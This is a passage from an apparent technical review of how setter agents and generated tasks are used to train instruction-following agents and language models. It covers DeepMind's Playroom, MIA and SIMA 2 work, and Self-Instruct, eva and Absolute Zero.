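Interactive training had uneven effects. The researchers also ran six scripted tests, in which a program gave simple instructions and checked the results. Interactive training raised the score for lifting a named object from 55% to 76%, and for putting one object near another from 19% to 32%. The score for counting objects went from 34% to 32%, and the score for saying whether an object was in the room fell from 69% to 61%. One likely reason is that the discriminator receives only about a second of video at a time, which is enough to recognize a person reaching for a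 duck but not to determine whether there are three chairs in the room.

On held-back recordings, the versions with interactive training also gave lower probabilities to the solvers' actual actions than the versions without it. Yet raters judged the interactively trained versions more capable, and they did better on scripted tests. Predicting each movement closely is a different skill from finishing the task, so a team that tracked only the cloning loss would have picked the weaker agent.

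Setter replay, which replaced half of the solver's generated requests with human ones, raised success from 46.8% to 57.0%. The two solvers otherwise had the same practice setup, so the human requests were more useful for training than the generated ones they replaced. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from the garbled requests of early training, which a better-trained setter would not make, and how much from faults that lasted. The main comparison also had no solver that practised only on replayed human requests, which would be needed to measure how much the imitated setter contributed to the mixture.

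These gaps are based on few training runs. The researchers trained each version twice and kept the run that did better overall on the scripted tests.

The best solver did about as well with live people as with replayed ones. When a person played the setter in real time, raters judged the solver successful in 59.0% of episodes. Four versions of the solver were tested this way, in 27,895 episodes total. The researchers suggest that the best solver did slightly better with live people because they can step out of its way. Live requests are a stronger test than generated tasks because they come from outside the training loop, but these people worked from the same kind of cues as the contractors in the recordings. The result shows that practice with an imitated setter carried over to human setters, at least for the kinds of requests the researchers had listed.

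Agents with interactive training still needed human recordings. The researchers trained versions on a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter and a half of the data, and each doubling raised scores on the scripted tests by about the same amount. On instruction tasks, scores rose faster with more data for the version with interactive training than for the version without it, so interactive training seems to have made each recording more useful.

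Varied recordings also improved training. The researchers set aside about 73,000 episodes in which people had asked for something to be put, placed or positioned. A network trained on an eighth of these episodes, plus episodes of every other kind of request, placed objects better than one trained only on the full 73,000. A setter that asks only for placing would therefore be a poor source of training tasks, even for placing.

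### Simulated episodes as training data

For the last column, the same network played both roles without any human recording, and raters judged each role separately. Both roles succeeded in 39.6% of episodes.

If a developer added these episodes to the human recordings and trained a network to imitate them all, the network would learn to copy faults, because three out of five episodes contain a bad request, a bad response or both. The developer could keep only the good episodes, generating about two and a half for each one kept. Generating episodes is easy, but somebody has to pick out the good ones.

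Reinforcement learning wastes fewer episodes, because a solver can also learn from failing at a sensible request. Only the episodes in which the setter went wrong are useless, and their share can be roughly estimated from the solver's 39.6% success rate. If the solver succeeded at the setter's sensible requests as often as at the contractors' requests, 57.0% of the time, then the setter made a sensible request in about 69% of episodes (0.396 ÷ 0.570 ≈ 0.69). On this estimate, about three in ten practice episodes were useless even at the end of training, and the share was higher if the setter's requests were easier than the contractors'.

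The researchers hoped to sort the episodes automatically, and thought that this might "open the door to using self-play". They trained a network on raters' verdicts about human solvers and then applied it to agents. It ranked agents well, and its predicted success rates closely followed the raters' across many versions of the agent. But it was much worse at judging single episodes. On the best agent's attempts, it averaged 62.5% accuracy across successes and failures, where guessing would average 50% and additional human raters averaged about 90%. For example, if 57% of attempts succeeded and the network were right equally often about successes and failures, about 69% of the attempts it approved would be real successes, a modest improvement over 57%.

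A network of this kind also cannot filter out invalid tasks, because it evaluates only the solver. If the researchers had used it, the solver would still have received requests for missing objects, and its failures on them would have looked like any other failures.

### MIA

A year later the group, now called the Interactive Agents Team, published *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), which describes the Multimodal Interactive Agent (MIA). MIA operated in the Playhouse, a larger environment with several rooms. The team again recorded pairs of people, this time in five-minute episodes with about four instructions each. The recordings totalled 2.94 years of play and included 778,808 different setter instructions. The cues now gave people more freedom. For example, one setter asked the solver to take any object and knock a tennis ball off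 a stool.

The 75% success rate in the paper's abstract is relative to human performance. DeepMind's summary of the work, *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021), reports that MIA succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, which was 75% of the human solvers' rate. The testers were cooperative and did not look for MIA's weaknesses. The 75% figure isn't comparable with the 59.0% from 2020, because the house, episode length and recordings had all changed.

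The team trained MIA without a setter agent, cloning only the solvers' side of the recordings. They kept the exercise of matching views to instructions, but dropped the discriminator, interactive training, setter replay and the exercise that relied on the simulator's records. Much of the improvement came from other sources, including more data, sharper visual processing and a new way of controlling movement, in which the agent looks at the room less often and plans eight small movements at a time.

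The team left out the setter partly because they wanted a simpler training method that used no information hidden from the agent. A setter would also have had no use, because a solver that learns only by cloning never acts during training. Even if the solver did act, it would have had no reward to learn from once the discriminator was gone. The team wrote that training setters on the human setters' recordings "remains unexplored", which is odd, since their own 2020 network had learned to set tasks from such recordings. They contrasted the Playhouse with games like Go, where both players have the same role and every game ends in a result that both can learn from.

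When trained on the old Playroom recordings, MIA outscored the 2020 cloning agent by 20% on average on the scripted tests. But the cloning agent had no interactive training, so this result doesn't show that imitated setters had failed, or whether MIA would have gained from practising with a setter, as an earlier agent had.

People could also teach MIA a new kind of task with relatively few additional demonstrations. Nobody in the original recordings asked a solver to clear a table or shelf, and MIA couldn't do it. After about an hour of human demonstrations, it came close to its best performance on the task. It learned to handle and describe an unfamiliar object, a drum, from less than 12 hours of demonstrations. An imitated setter could not easily have introduced either task, since it learns what to ask for from the same recordings and would seldom, if ever, have asked for a table to be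 cleared. Imitation helps keep a setter from inventing tasks that nobody wants, but it also makes the setter unlikely to ask for tasks that aren't in the recordings.

To bring back a setter, DeepMind again needed a reward for the solver. By 2022 its Interactive Agents Team had trained a reward model on human judgements, and *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used that model to directly compare setters trained to imitate people with replayed human setters. DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), whose training worlds still include the Playhouse, can learn in unfamiliar worlds from tasks and rewards that the general model Gemini supplies.

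## Imitated setters compared with replayed human tasks (2022)

Once DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team had a reward model, its solvers could practise again. An appendix to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* briefly compares practice on replayed human requests with practice on requests from an imitated setter. Whether the imitated setter could replace the recorded human tasks depended on how hard the test was.

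### A reward for progress

To train the reward model, the team recorded people making requests of a solver trained by behavioural cloning. In some episodes, another person watched through the solver's camera, took over when it failed, finished the task and handed back control. Annotators then scanned videos of these episodes, and of people playing with each other, and marked the moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. If the request was to put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom, picking up the duck counted as progress and wandering into a different room as an error. A solver could also earn a positive mark by asking a relevant question, such as which of two balls to put in the box. Annotators made 5.1 million marks, about 14 per five-minute episode.

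Researchers who train language models on human judgements often ask a rater which of two answers to the same question is better. That works less well here because two episodes usually take place in different houses and involve different requests, so the team compared moments within a single episode instead.

The reward model is a network that takes in everything the solver has seen and heard up to a given moment and outputs a number *U*, the *utility*, which should rise as the solver gets closer to doing what the person asked. Training uses pairs of moments from one episode. If the earlier moment has utility *U*₁ and the later one *U*₂, the loss depends on the marks between them:

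$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma(U_2 - U_1) & \text{if all the marks are positive,} \\ -\ln \sigma(U_1 - U_2) & \text{if all the marks are negative,} \\ C\,(U_2 - U_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks.} \end{cases}$$

σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability, and *C* sets the weight of the unmarked stretches. The loss leaves out pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. Suppose the network assigns the later moment a utility 2 higher than the earlier one's. If the annotator marked progress in between, the loss is 0.13. If the annotator marked an error, the loss is 2.13, and training lowers the later moment's utility relative to the earlier one's.

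The team also introduced errors deliberately. In about a third of the training episodes, they replaced the instruction or a solver's remark with one from another episode, so that what the solver did or said no longer matched the request. This encouraged the network to use the instruction.

During practice, the solver's reward at each step is the change in utility,

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t),$$

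where *x_t* stands for everything up to step *t*. If picking up the duck raises the utility from 1.0 to 1.8, the solver earns 0.8. If it then drops the duck and the utility falls back to 1.0, it loses 0.8. The rewards in an episode add up to the final utility minus the initial one, so a solver should gain nothing by picking up the same duck again and again.

The team discounted rewards by a factor of 0.96 for each step of delay, which leaves a small loophole. When the agent picks up the duck, a loss of 0.8 ten steps later counts as only 0.53. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a related reward model for robots that avoids this by discounting the later utility before subtracting the earlier one. Their work also supports the decision to mark errors. Many robot reward models learn from successful demonstrations and treat elapsed time as progress, so they may keep rewarding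 a robot that has just dropped a cup. Average success across 40 simulated tasks was 18 points higher with a model that had also learned from drops and recoveries than with a reward for finishing alone.

The DeepMind team acknowledged a weakness in marks of this kind. Annotators tend to judge what happens over the next few moments, so a solver may learn to avoid a step that usually counts as an error, even when a longer task requires it.

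### Practice on replayed requests

The solver started as a copy of the cloned agent. It then practised by setter replay on the team's recordings, and the reward model scored the results. During this practice, the solver also kept imitating human recordings.

A replayed setter cannot react to the solver. In the original episodes, people watched the solver and decided when to make the next request. In replay, each request arrives when it did in the recording, even if the new solver is still working on the previous one. The replayed setter also cannot answer questions. The reward model would probably still reward the solver for asking a relevant question, since annotators marked such questions as progress, but the solver gets no practice at using the answer.

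The same difficulty arises with today's software agents. *PersonaForge* (2026) finds that people pointed out errors in 38.7% of their multi-turn conversations with tool-using agents. More than a third of those corrections came after the agent had run a tool. A recorded conversation contains corrections only for the original agent's errors, so replaying it with a new agent leaves any different errors uncorrected.

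It is less clear how much a setter that never reacts hurts the solver on average. *TurnFlow* (2026) tested language models on 200 matched cases, once with a recorded user's turns and once with a simulated user that reacted to the model. The pass rates were 35.0% and 36.5%, a difference of three cases. But this result comes from testing, not training, and a solver trained for a long time with such a setter might pick up worse habits than a single test would show.

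Replay is also limited to the tasks in the database, though this one was very large. DeepMind put the whole collection at more than 25 years of interaction. The solver's modelled reward rose about as much on recordings held back from training as on those it practised on, so it wasn't just memorizing particular houses and requests. But the held-back recordings came from the same kinds of session, so they don't test how the solver would handle a kind of request that nobody had recorded.

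Collecting more human data is one way around this limit, though it takes a lot of human work. The team collected 55,000 episodes in which people asked the cloned agent to build various kinds of towers, annotated them, and trained a new reward model and solver. They then repeated the process with another 66,000 episodes collected using the improved solver. The cloned agent succeeded at building towers 28% of the time, the first new solver 57%, and the second 72%, compared with 61% for human players.

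### Results with live testers

After practice on replayed requests of all kinds, the solver succeeded in 89% of live interactions. The testers played the setter for five minutes at a time, made 3.5 requests on average and judged each result themselves. The team reported the solver's success rate as 93% of the human level in one place and 92% in another, which implies that human solvers succeeded about 96% of the time.

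On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates of imitation training, but adding practice roughly doubled its success rate. The practised solver also beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters. The gains were larger for physical tasks than for answering questions.

### The same practice with imitated setters

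The team recognized the limits of replay and saw trained setters as a promising way around them. They wrote that a useful setter has to produce requests that are coherent, possible in the house, and varied. They used behavioural cloning to train setters to make requests and ask questions as people did, with the same network design as the solver. Then they froze the setters and had new solvers practise with them. The 2020 agents had also practised with an imitated setter, but in that work one network played both roles and a discriminator supplied the reward.

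With live testers, solvers that had practised with imitated setters did as well as solvers that had practised on replayed requests.

They did worse on a more controlled test, which the team had introduced in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022). The test replays a recording, forcing the solver's body to do what the original solver did until a chosen moment, such as just after the request. Every solver therefore faces the same requests. The solver then takes control and has a fixed time to finish. It gets ten attempts at each scenario, and people watch the videos and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Across many earlier agents, rankings on this test agreed fairly well with rankings by live testers, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for scripted tests.

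The team tested the solvers on 162 scenarios from sessions in which it had told people to give the agent requests it would struggle with. Solvers trained with imitated setters scored significantly worse than those trained on replayed human tasks. The team suspected that the most challenging scenarios caused the gap, so it tested the solvers again on an older set, with ten scenarios in each of 16 categories, taken from ordinary sessions between two people. The two kinds of solver did equally well on that set.

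The team showed all three results as bars in a chart and gave no exact figures in the text, so only the direction of the gap on the hard scenarios is clear, not its size.

Many of the 162 requests look ordinary, such as "Lift boat in pantry". Others describe an object by what it does, as in "Bring me 2 water swimming objects", or add a condition, like putting three red objects in a row from small to big. Nearly a quarter involve arranging several objects, such as in a row or tower. A few, including a request to eat two fruits, seem impossible, which would lower every solver's score.

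The test also does not measure whether solvers trained with imitated setters are better at conversing with a responsive setter. After the solver takes control, the setter stands still and says nothing, because the team thought that replayed actions would rarely make sense by then. Live testing could have revealed such an advantage, but the two kinds of solver performed equally well.

### How a live score can hide the gap

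Live testers choose their own requests, and most of those may be easy. Take two invented solvers:

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | Live score if 5% of requests are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 95% | 40% | 92.3% |
| Solver B | 93% | 55% | 91.1% |

Solver A scores slightly higher with live testers, although on a test of only hard requests it would score 40% and the other solver 55%. With these numbers, A leads as long as hard requests make up less than about 12% of the total.

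Testers may also adjust their requests to the solver. The team had noticed earlier that people gave somewhat easier instructions to less capable agents. If testers gave solver A hard requests only 2% of the time, its live score would rise to 93.9%, and its weakness would be even harder to see. As agents improve, people who find that an agent can fetch a ball will probably start asking for more. The share of hard requests is therefore likely to grow, and the gap that did not show up in live testing in 2022 would matter more.

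### Why the hard requests suffered

The team didn't test why imitated setters produced weaker solvers on hard requests, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

Imitated setters may favour common requests. The cloning loss averages over everything people typed, so a kind of request that makes up 1% of the recordings contributes little to it. A setter can learn to ask for a ball very well and for a triangle of books very badly and still have a low loss. The evidence for this from 2020 is weak, because that year's setter used only slightly less varied wording than people did, and the difference was within the margin of error. Replay doesn't have this bias, because it repeats rare requests as often as they occur in the recordings and in people's own words. A bias towards common requests is the explanation that best fits the pattern of results, because it would produce a gap on unusual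 requests and none on ordinary ones.

Some of the imitated setters' requests were probably impossible. If these were spread evenly across requests, they would slow learning in general, and the solvers would probably have fallen behind on easy tests too. But errors are likely to be more common in complicated requests. In 2020, the setter named objects that were in the room 69% of the time, compared with 87% for people. At those rates, if errors were independent, a request naming three objects would be possible about 33% of the time from the setter and 66% of the time from a person. A solver trained on the setter's requests would then waste about twice as much of its practice on complicated requests, where it most needed practice. The 2022 setters were probably more accurate, which would shrink this effect.

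The reward model may also have been less reliable on generated requests, because annotators had marked only episodes in which people set the tasks. The team warned that such a model is useful only for judging behaviour close to what annotators have seen, and the same probably applies to requests. A strangely worded instruction could lead it to reward the wrong action, or nothing. Annotating some episodes with imitated setters would show whether this happened and might correct the problem.

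A more mundane possibility is that the two groups of solvers trained on tasks based on different recordings. The team didn't specify in the appendix which sessions the setters had imitated. If the replayed tasks included more from sessions in which people were trying to challenge the agent, the replay-trained solvers had practised on tasks closer to the hard test.

Several experiments could help separate these explanations. People could judge whether the setters' requests were possible, with results given for each kind of request. Another solver could practise on replayed requests with the rare kinds removed. A third experiment could mix replayed and generated requests, as DeepMind did in 2020, since the two sources have different faults. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) later made a similar comparison for chat assistants, varying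 only the simulated user each assistant trained with.

### Scripted tasks as a control

The team also trained solvers on the six kinds of scripted task that it had used as tests since 2020. The instructions could always be carried out, and a rule set the rewards from the simulator's records, so nothing had to be learned from human judgements.

These solvers did well on the scripted tests and poorly on the 162 human requests. The team thought they couldn't generalize to the variety of things people ask for. That is plausible, but the control changed both the tasks and the reward, and scripted rewards have their own faults. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports that it was hard to list every acceptable name for a colour, since "cyan" and "light blue" may both be right. Correcting the rule for counting changed the measured score by as much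 as 30%. A solver trained on such a rule may learn the rule's mistakes. Training on scripted tasks with the learned reward model would show how much of the poor performance came from the tasks alone.

Solvers trained with imitated setters matched those trained on replayed human tasks, both with live testers and on ordinary human requests, and did worse only on the hard set. Copying people's requests, even imperfectly, seems to preserve much of the variety that the control's six templates leave out.

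DeepMind's later work on game worlds, *SIMA 2*, used a different kind of setter: Gemini, prompted to give the solver tasks that were likely to be achievable from the current state of the game. Unlike a recording, Gemini could change the task while the solver was acting, and developers could direct it towards weak skills by giving it the solver's test results. After this practice, the solver could build a shelter within an hour in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on before, while a person gave it instructions. But most of the tasks in SIMA 2's main round of reinforcement learning still came from people, who explored the games from random starting points and suggested things to do. The team then removed the tasks that a person couldn't finish in the time allowed. The ASKA experiment didn't include a solver trained on replayed human requests for comparison, so it can't show whether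 a prompted setter would have closed the 2022 gap.

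## Language models as task writers, 2022–2025

DeepMind's cloned setters probably made few requests of a kind not found in the recordings they learned from. A general language model has already learned from a vast amount of text in which people make requests, such as exam questions, customer emails and posts on programming forums. Given a handful of sample instructions, it can write thousands more, including some on subjects not covered in the samples.

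Sensibly worded tasks therefore became easy to produce, but each task still had to fit its situation. A setter that writes text tasks can make up the situation along with the instruction, such as a paragraph and a request to summarize it. A setter in a game has to look at the screen and work out what is possible there. This is probably why prompted setters caught on first for text and reached DeepMind's virtual worlds about three years later.

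### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used OpenAI's GPT-3, in a version that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. A program then repeated four steps:

1. It drew eight instructions from the pool of tasks, six by people and two from earlier rounds, and prompted GPT-3 with them to write new ones.
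2. GPT-3 labelled each new instruction as a classification task or not. A classification task has a small set of possible answers, such as whether a tweet is political.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input for the task, if it needed one, and an answer.
4. Filters removed faulty or repetitive items, and the rest joined the pool.

The program needed the labels because GPT-3's examples for a classification task mostly had the same answer. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without any. For classification tasks, the program therefore had GPT-3 choose the answer first and then write an input to match.

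The main filter rejected any instruction too similar to one already in the pool. It measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which scores two texts from 0 to 1 by the longest series of words they share in the same order. "Lift the red duck" and "please lift the red duck" score 0.89, above the limit of 0.7, so the pool could hold only one of them. "Translate this sentence into French" and "Put the text below in French" ask for the same thing but score about 0.18, so both could stay. Other filters dropped instructions that mentioned images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process, and examples whose answer merely repeated the input, but none checked whether an answer was right.

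Self-Instruct (Wang et al., 2022) used GPT-3 in a loop to generate 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. Wang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 to reproduce the answers it had written. The model learned by imitation rather than practice, and its progress had no effect on which tasks came next.

### Flaws in the generated tasks

One of the researchers checked 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one example each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the answer was acceptable in 58%. Only 54% of the examples met all three criteria.

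The answers were therefore a bigger problem than the tasks. The setter's wrong answers became training data, whereas in reinforcement learning they would do no harm because the solver learns from its own attempts. Wang and colleagues thought the flawed examples helped anyway, because most were partly correct or at least in the right format.

The Self-Instruct researchers tested the effect of the answers by having text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, rewrite all of them while the tasks stayed the same. GPT-3 did 10% better after training on the rewritten answers. The developers of Alpaca, a 2023 model, also took their answers from text-davinci-003 and used the Self-Instruct method to write the tasks, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). That paper also describes a way to broaden the range of tasks, in which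 a model lists topics, a program removes duplicates, and the model writes instructions for each remaining topic.

The audit didn't cover whether anyone would want the tasks done, so an instruction could count as valid even if no user would type it.

### Generated tasks against human-written ones

Wang and colleagues first tested GPT-3 on 119 unfamiliar tasks from the Super-NaturalInstructions collection. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer.

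| What GPT-3 trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| No instructions | 6.8 |
| Human-written tasks from another research collection | 37.9 |
| Self-Instruct tasks | 39.9 |
| OpenAI's user data and human annotations (InstructGPT, first version) | 40.8 |
| Other tasks from the same collection as the test | 49.5 |
| Self-Instruct tasks, then tasks from the same collection | 51.6 |

The 33-point gain from Self-Instruct is less impressive than it looks because the baseline was weak. Before instruction tuning, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, so even flawed examples could teach it a lot about the form of an answer. Training on human-written tasks from the same collection as the test worked much better than training on generated ones.

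The ranking changed on a second test. The researchers wrote 252 new instructions for everyday uses such as email, social media and programming, and graded the models' answers. GPT-3 trained on generated tasks did far better than GPT-3 trained on either research collection. It was only 5 percentage points behind the first InstructGPT when answers with minor imperfections counted as acceptable. The researchers did the grading themselves, which calls for some caution, but the gap between the GPT-3 models was large.

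People wrote all the tasks in the research collections, but the tasks were a poor sample of what people ask for. Many were classification exercises that suited researchers. A comparison between generated and human-written tasks therefore depends on who wrote the human ones and why.

Improvement on the everyday instructions nearly levelled off after about 16,000 generated tasks. Wang and colleagues also expected the method to help most with kinds of task that are common in GPT-3's original training text, which would leave the model weak on unusual requests. DeepMind's imitated setters may have had a similar bias towards common requests.

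### eva

Self-Instruct did not adapt its tasks to what the solver had already mastered. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, used the solver's results to decide which tasks to build on. Their method, eva, applies to language models the idea of regret, which Dennis and colleagues had used to design mazes. The solver was Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model that could already follow instructions. Training started with 10,000 prompts, mostly written by people.

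A prompt's regret is the gap between the solver's score and the score of the best possible solver. Nobody has the best possible solver, so eva compares the solver's answers with each other. In the main version, the solver writes six answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program computes

$$\text{info}(x) = \max_i r(x, y_i) - \min_i r(x, y_i),$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y_i* is one of the answers and *r* is the reward model's score. Suppose the six answers to a request for a wedding toast score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The prompt's value is 0.7, because the solver can write a good toast but usually doesn't. If all six answers score 0.9, or all score 0.1, the value is 0. The measure plays the same part as a success rate between 0 and 1, but it also works for requests that have no single right answer.

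The program then draws a quarter of the prompts, with probabilities proportional to these values, and a language model rewrites each one four times. Some rewrites add a constraint, require more steps of reasoning or replace a general term with a specific one, such as "a wearable fitness tracker with GPS" for "a device". Others are new prompts inspired by the old one. In the next round of training, 80% of the prompts are rewrites and 20% are originals. One set of rewriting instructions requires each prompt to sound like a real user's. Apart from the human prompts eva starts from, only requirements like this keep its prompts close to *h*.

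Ye and colleagues called this "asymmetric self-play", after Alice and Bob. But the rewriting model is prompted, not trained, and the solver's results serve only as a measure of difficulty for choosing which prompts to rewrite. The title of the later conference version, *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, no longer includes "self-play".

The main test was Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts drawn from questions real users had asked chatbots. GPT-4 judged whether the solver's answer to each prompt beat one from an older GPT-4. The table shows the solver's win rate after training with each of four algorithms, all of which learn from the reward model's preferences among the solver's answers.

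| Algorithm | First round, human prompts | Second round, eva's prompts | Second round, new human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| SPPO | 55.7% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| SimPO | 52.3% | 60.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 54.8% | 60.3% | 57.2% |

Eva's prompts gave better results every time, although with 500 questions the random error is about two points, and only the SimPO gain is much larger than that. In a version that rewrote prompts continuously during reinforcement learning, the solver reached 62.4% after training on 30,000 prompts, all taken or derived from the original 10,000. Training on 60,000 human prompts gave 62.7%. Eva thus replaced about 50,000 human prompts. Without a result for 30,000 human prompts, it isn't clear which kind helped more per prompt.

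Ye and colleagues also varied how eva chose prompts, which helps separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting. With DPO, rewriting randomly chosen prompts gave 57.5%, less than the 59.8% from new human prompts. Choosing the prompts to rewrite by regret gave 60.1%. The rewritten prompts therefore matched new human ones only when the originals were chosen by regret. The human prompts were not selected this way, so choosing them by regret from a larger pool would have been a fairer comparison.

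The exact measure used to choose prompts may not matter much. Favouring prompts with a high average reward gave 58.5%, and favouring those with a low average gave 56.7%. But choosing the prompts with the smallest spread in reward gave 52.3%, which removed nearly all the benefit of the second round. Avoiding prompts that teach the solver nothing seems to matter more.

Eva's benefits were mostly on hard questions. On AlpacaEval, a broader set of 805 questions, training with DPO raised the solver's score from 55.0% to 55.4% with eva's prompts and to 55.7% with new human ones. In DeepMind's 2022 experiment, by contrast, tasks from setters trained to imitate people had worked as well as human tasks on ordinary requests but worse on hard ones. If eva has a weakness, it is on ordinary questions, perhaps because it is instructed to write harder prompts.

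There were also signs of task drift, as a growing share of the prompts in successive rounds were about mathematics and programming. Yet the DPO-trained solver's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.6% to 24.3%. If users don't ask for more mathematics as the solver improves, this trend moves the training prompts away from *h*. Ye and colleagues also warned that the rewritten prompts could move beyond what the reward model had learned to judge, since they kept that model fixed.

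### Gemini as setter and judge

SIMA 2 sees a game's screen and operates a keyboard and mouse as a person would. DeepMind built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, and trained it mostly on recordings of people playing. To let it practise in games it hadn't seen, DeepMind added two more Gemini models, one to set tasks and one to judge the results.

The setter, Gemini, watches the running game and proposes tasks that look achievable, even in games it plays badly. *SIMA 2* reports that Gemini Flash-Lite, without training on gameplay, succeeded at 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. Gemini can only guess whether a task is possible, whereas Alice proved it by doing the task first. The DeepMind team did not publish an audit of Gemini's tasks like the one for Self-Instruct.

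Commercial games don't generally let outside programs read their internal state, so no simple rule can check whether the solver has "gathered the berries". Instead, Gemini acts as the judge, watching a video of each attempt and scoring it from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. The rubric covers whether the solver finished the task and whether it did so directly, so unnecessary actions lower the score. The team used a small set of examples to adjust the rubric's wording until the scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of attempts. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The solver then trains on its own scored attempts.

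### Practice in a new game

The team tried this in the survival game ASKA, which was new to the solver. In the first experiment, people wrote the tasks so that the team could measure the effect of practice separately from that of the setter. The tasks included picking up sticks, sleeping in the shelter, putting out a campfire and opening the menu of a workshop hut. At first the solver succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice it succeeded on all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played the game for at least several hours.

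The solver learned new things, such as how to put out a campfire and find a rain collector. But the comparison with people is weak evidence of human-level play, because the Gemini judge that supplied the training reward also produced the final scores. The solver had been trained to score well with that judge, whereas the human players had not, and people may have lost points for stopping to look around. The solver also seems to have practised on the same tasks that the team used to measure it.

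The team had automatic tests for ASKA that look for particular text on the screen, and newcomers to the game passed about 32% of a sample of them on their first attempt. The solver's results on those tests before and after practice would have shown whether it had improved by a more independent standard than Gemini's.

In the second experiment, Gemini also wrote the tasks. The researchers prompted it to favour skills that help a player progress through the game, namely gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building. The setter received the solver's scores. The solver had trouble with ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike those in its training games, but learned to use it after the setter assigned more practice.

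A person then instructed the solver step by step through the game's technology tree, the order in which tools and buildings become available. The solver built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than SIMA 1 (its predecessor) or SIMA 2 without the extra practice. This is better evidence than the scores on the fixed tasks, because the instructions came from a person and whether the solver built the shelter doesn't depend on Gemini's scoring.

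The researchers had still decided what the solver would be good at by telling the setter to favour progression, which they then tested. A player who wanted help with farming or defending a village might have found the solver less useful. Recordings of people determine the mix of tasks from an imitated setter, whereas much of a prompted setter's mix depends on a few sentences written by the developer. How far that mix is from *h* depends on how well the developer has guessed what users want.

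The experiment didn't include a solver that practised on human-written tasks, so it can't measure the setter's value. Because SIMA 1 and the unpractised SIMA 2 had no training in ASKA, almost any sensible practice in the game might have put the solver ahead of them.

DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* describes the solver as learning in new games "without additional human-generated data". This is fair for the demonstrations, since nobody played ASKA for the solver to copy. But people wrote the first experiment's tasks, the setter's prompt and the judge's rubric, and human preferences were used to calibrate the scores. This was still very little human work compared with the 5.1 million marks that annotators made for the 2022 reward model.

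### Transfer between generated worlds

The team also trained the solver in worlds from Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates an explorable scene from a description or an image. They trained it on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and tested it on tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom. Training raised the solver's scores on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks.

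This addresses one weakness of the fixed-task experiment in ASKA, because the solver improved on tasks it had not practised. But Gemini again provided the scores, so some of the gain could reflect habits that Gemini scores highly in any setting, such as heading straight for a target. Most of the tasks also involved finding the way to something. Searching a shop for sweets is useful practice for finding a mushroom in a wood, but it gives little practice in following instructions to build or repair things.

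## Self-play that starts with no human-written tasks (2025)

Self-Instruct and eva both generated new tasks from ones written entirely or mostly by people. In 2025 several groups did without these starting tasks and trained a setter only on how the solver performed, as in the 2017 Alice and Bob work. Two of the 2025 papers have "zero data" in the title, but this refers only to training tasks, since each method starts with a language model already trained on a vast amount of human text.

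Without human-written tasks, there are no human-written answers either, so the training program needs another way to check the solver's answers. Absolute Zero runs code, R-Zero takes a vote among the solver's own attempts, and Language Self-Play uses a reward model. Each successive method allows more kinds of task but checks answers less reliably.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model both to write small programming tasks and to solve them. Each task consists of a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. For example, a program that adds up the even numbers in a list returns 6 for the input [1, 2, 4]. The solver is given some of these parts and has to work out the missing one.

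- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces 6. The answer [6] counts too, because the checker runs the program on whatever the solver proposes.
- In *induction*, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that fits them. The checker also tries the program on inputs that the solver has not seen.

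For deduction and abduction, the setter writes only the program and the input. Python then runs the program to get the output, so the setter does not need to know the answer. The task is valid only if the program finishes without an error, returns something, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same result twice. Like Alice's demonstration to Bob, a successful run proves that the task has a solution.

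Training started from one example, a function that returns its input unchanged. After that, the setter's prompt included a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

The setter gets the usual reward for difficulty, which is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if every attempt fails. Although the reward is highest when only one attempt succeeds, the setter does better on average with moderately hard tasks than with very hard ones, because the solver often fails every attempt at a very hard task. If the solver has a 10% chance of success on each of eight attempts, it fails all eight 43% of the time, and the setter's average reward is 0.47. The average is highest, at 0.65, for tasks that the solver solves about a quarter of the time.

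### Absolute Zero against curated problems

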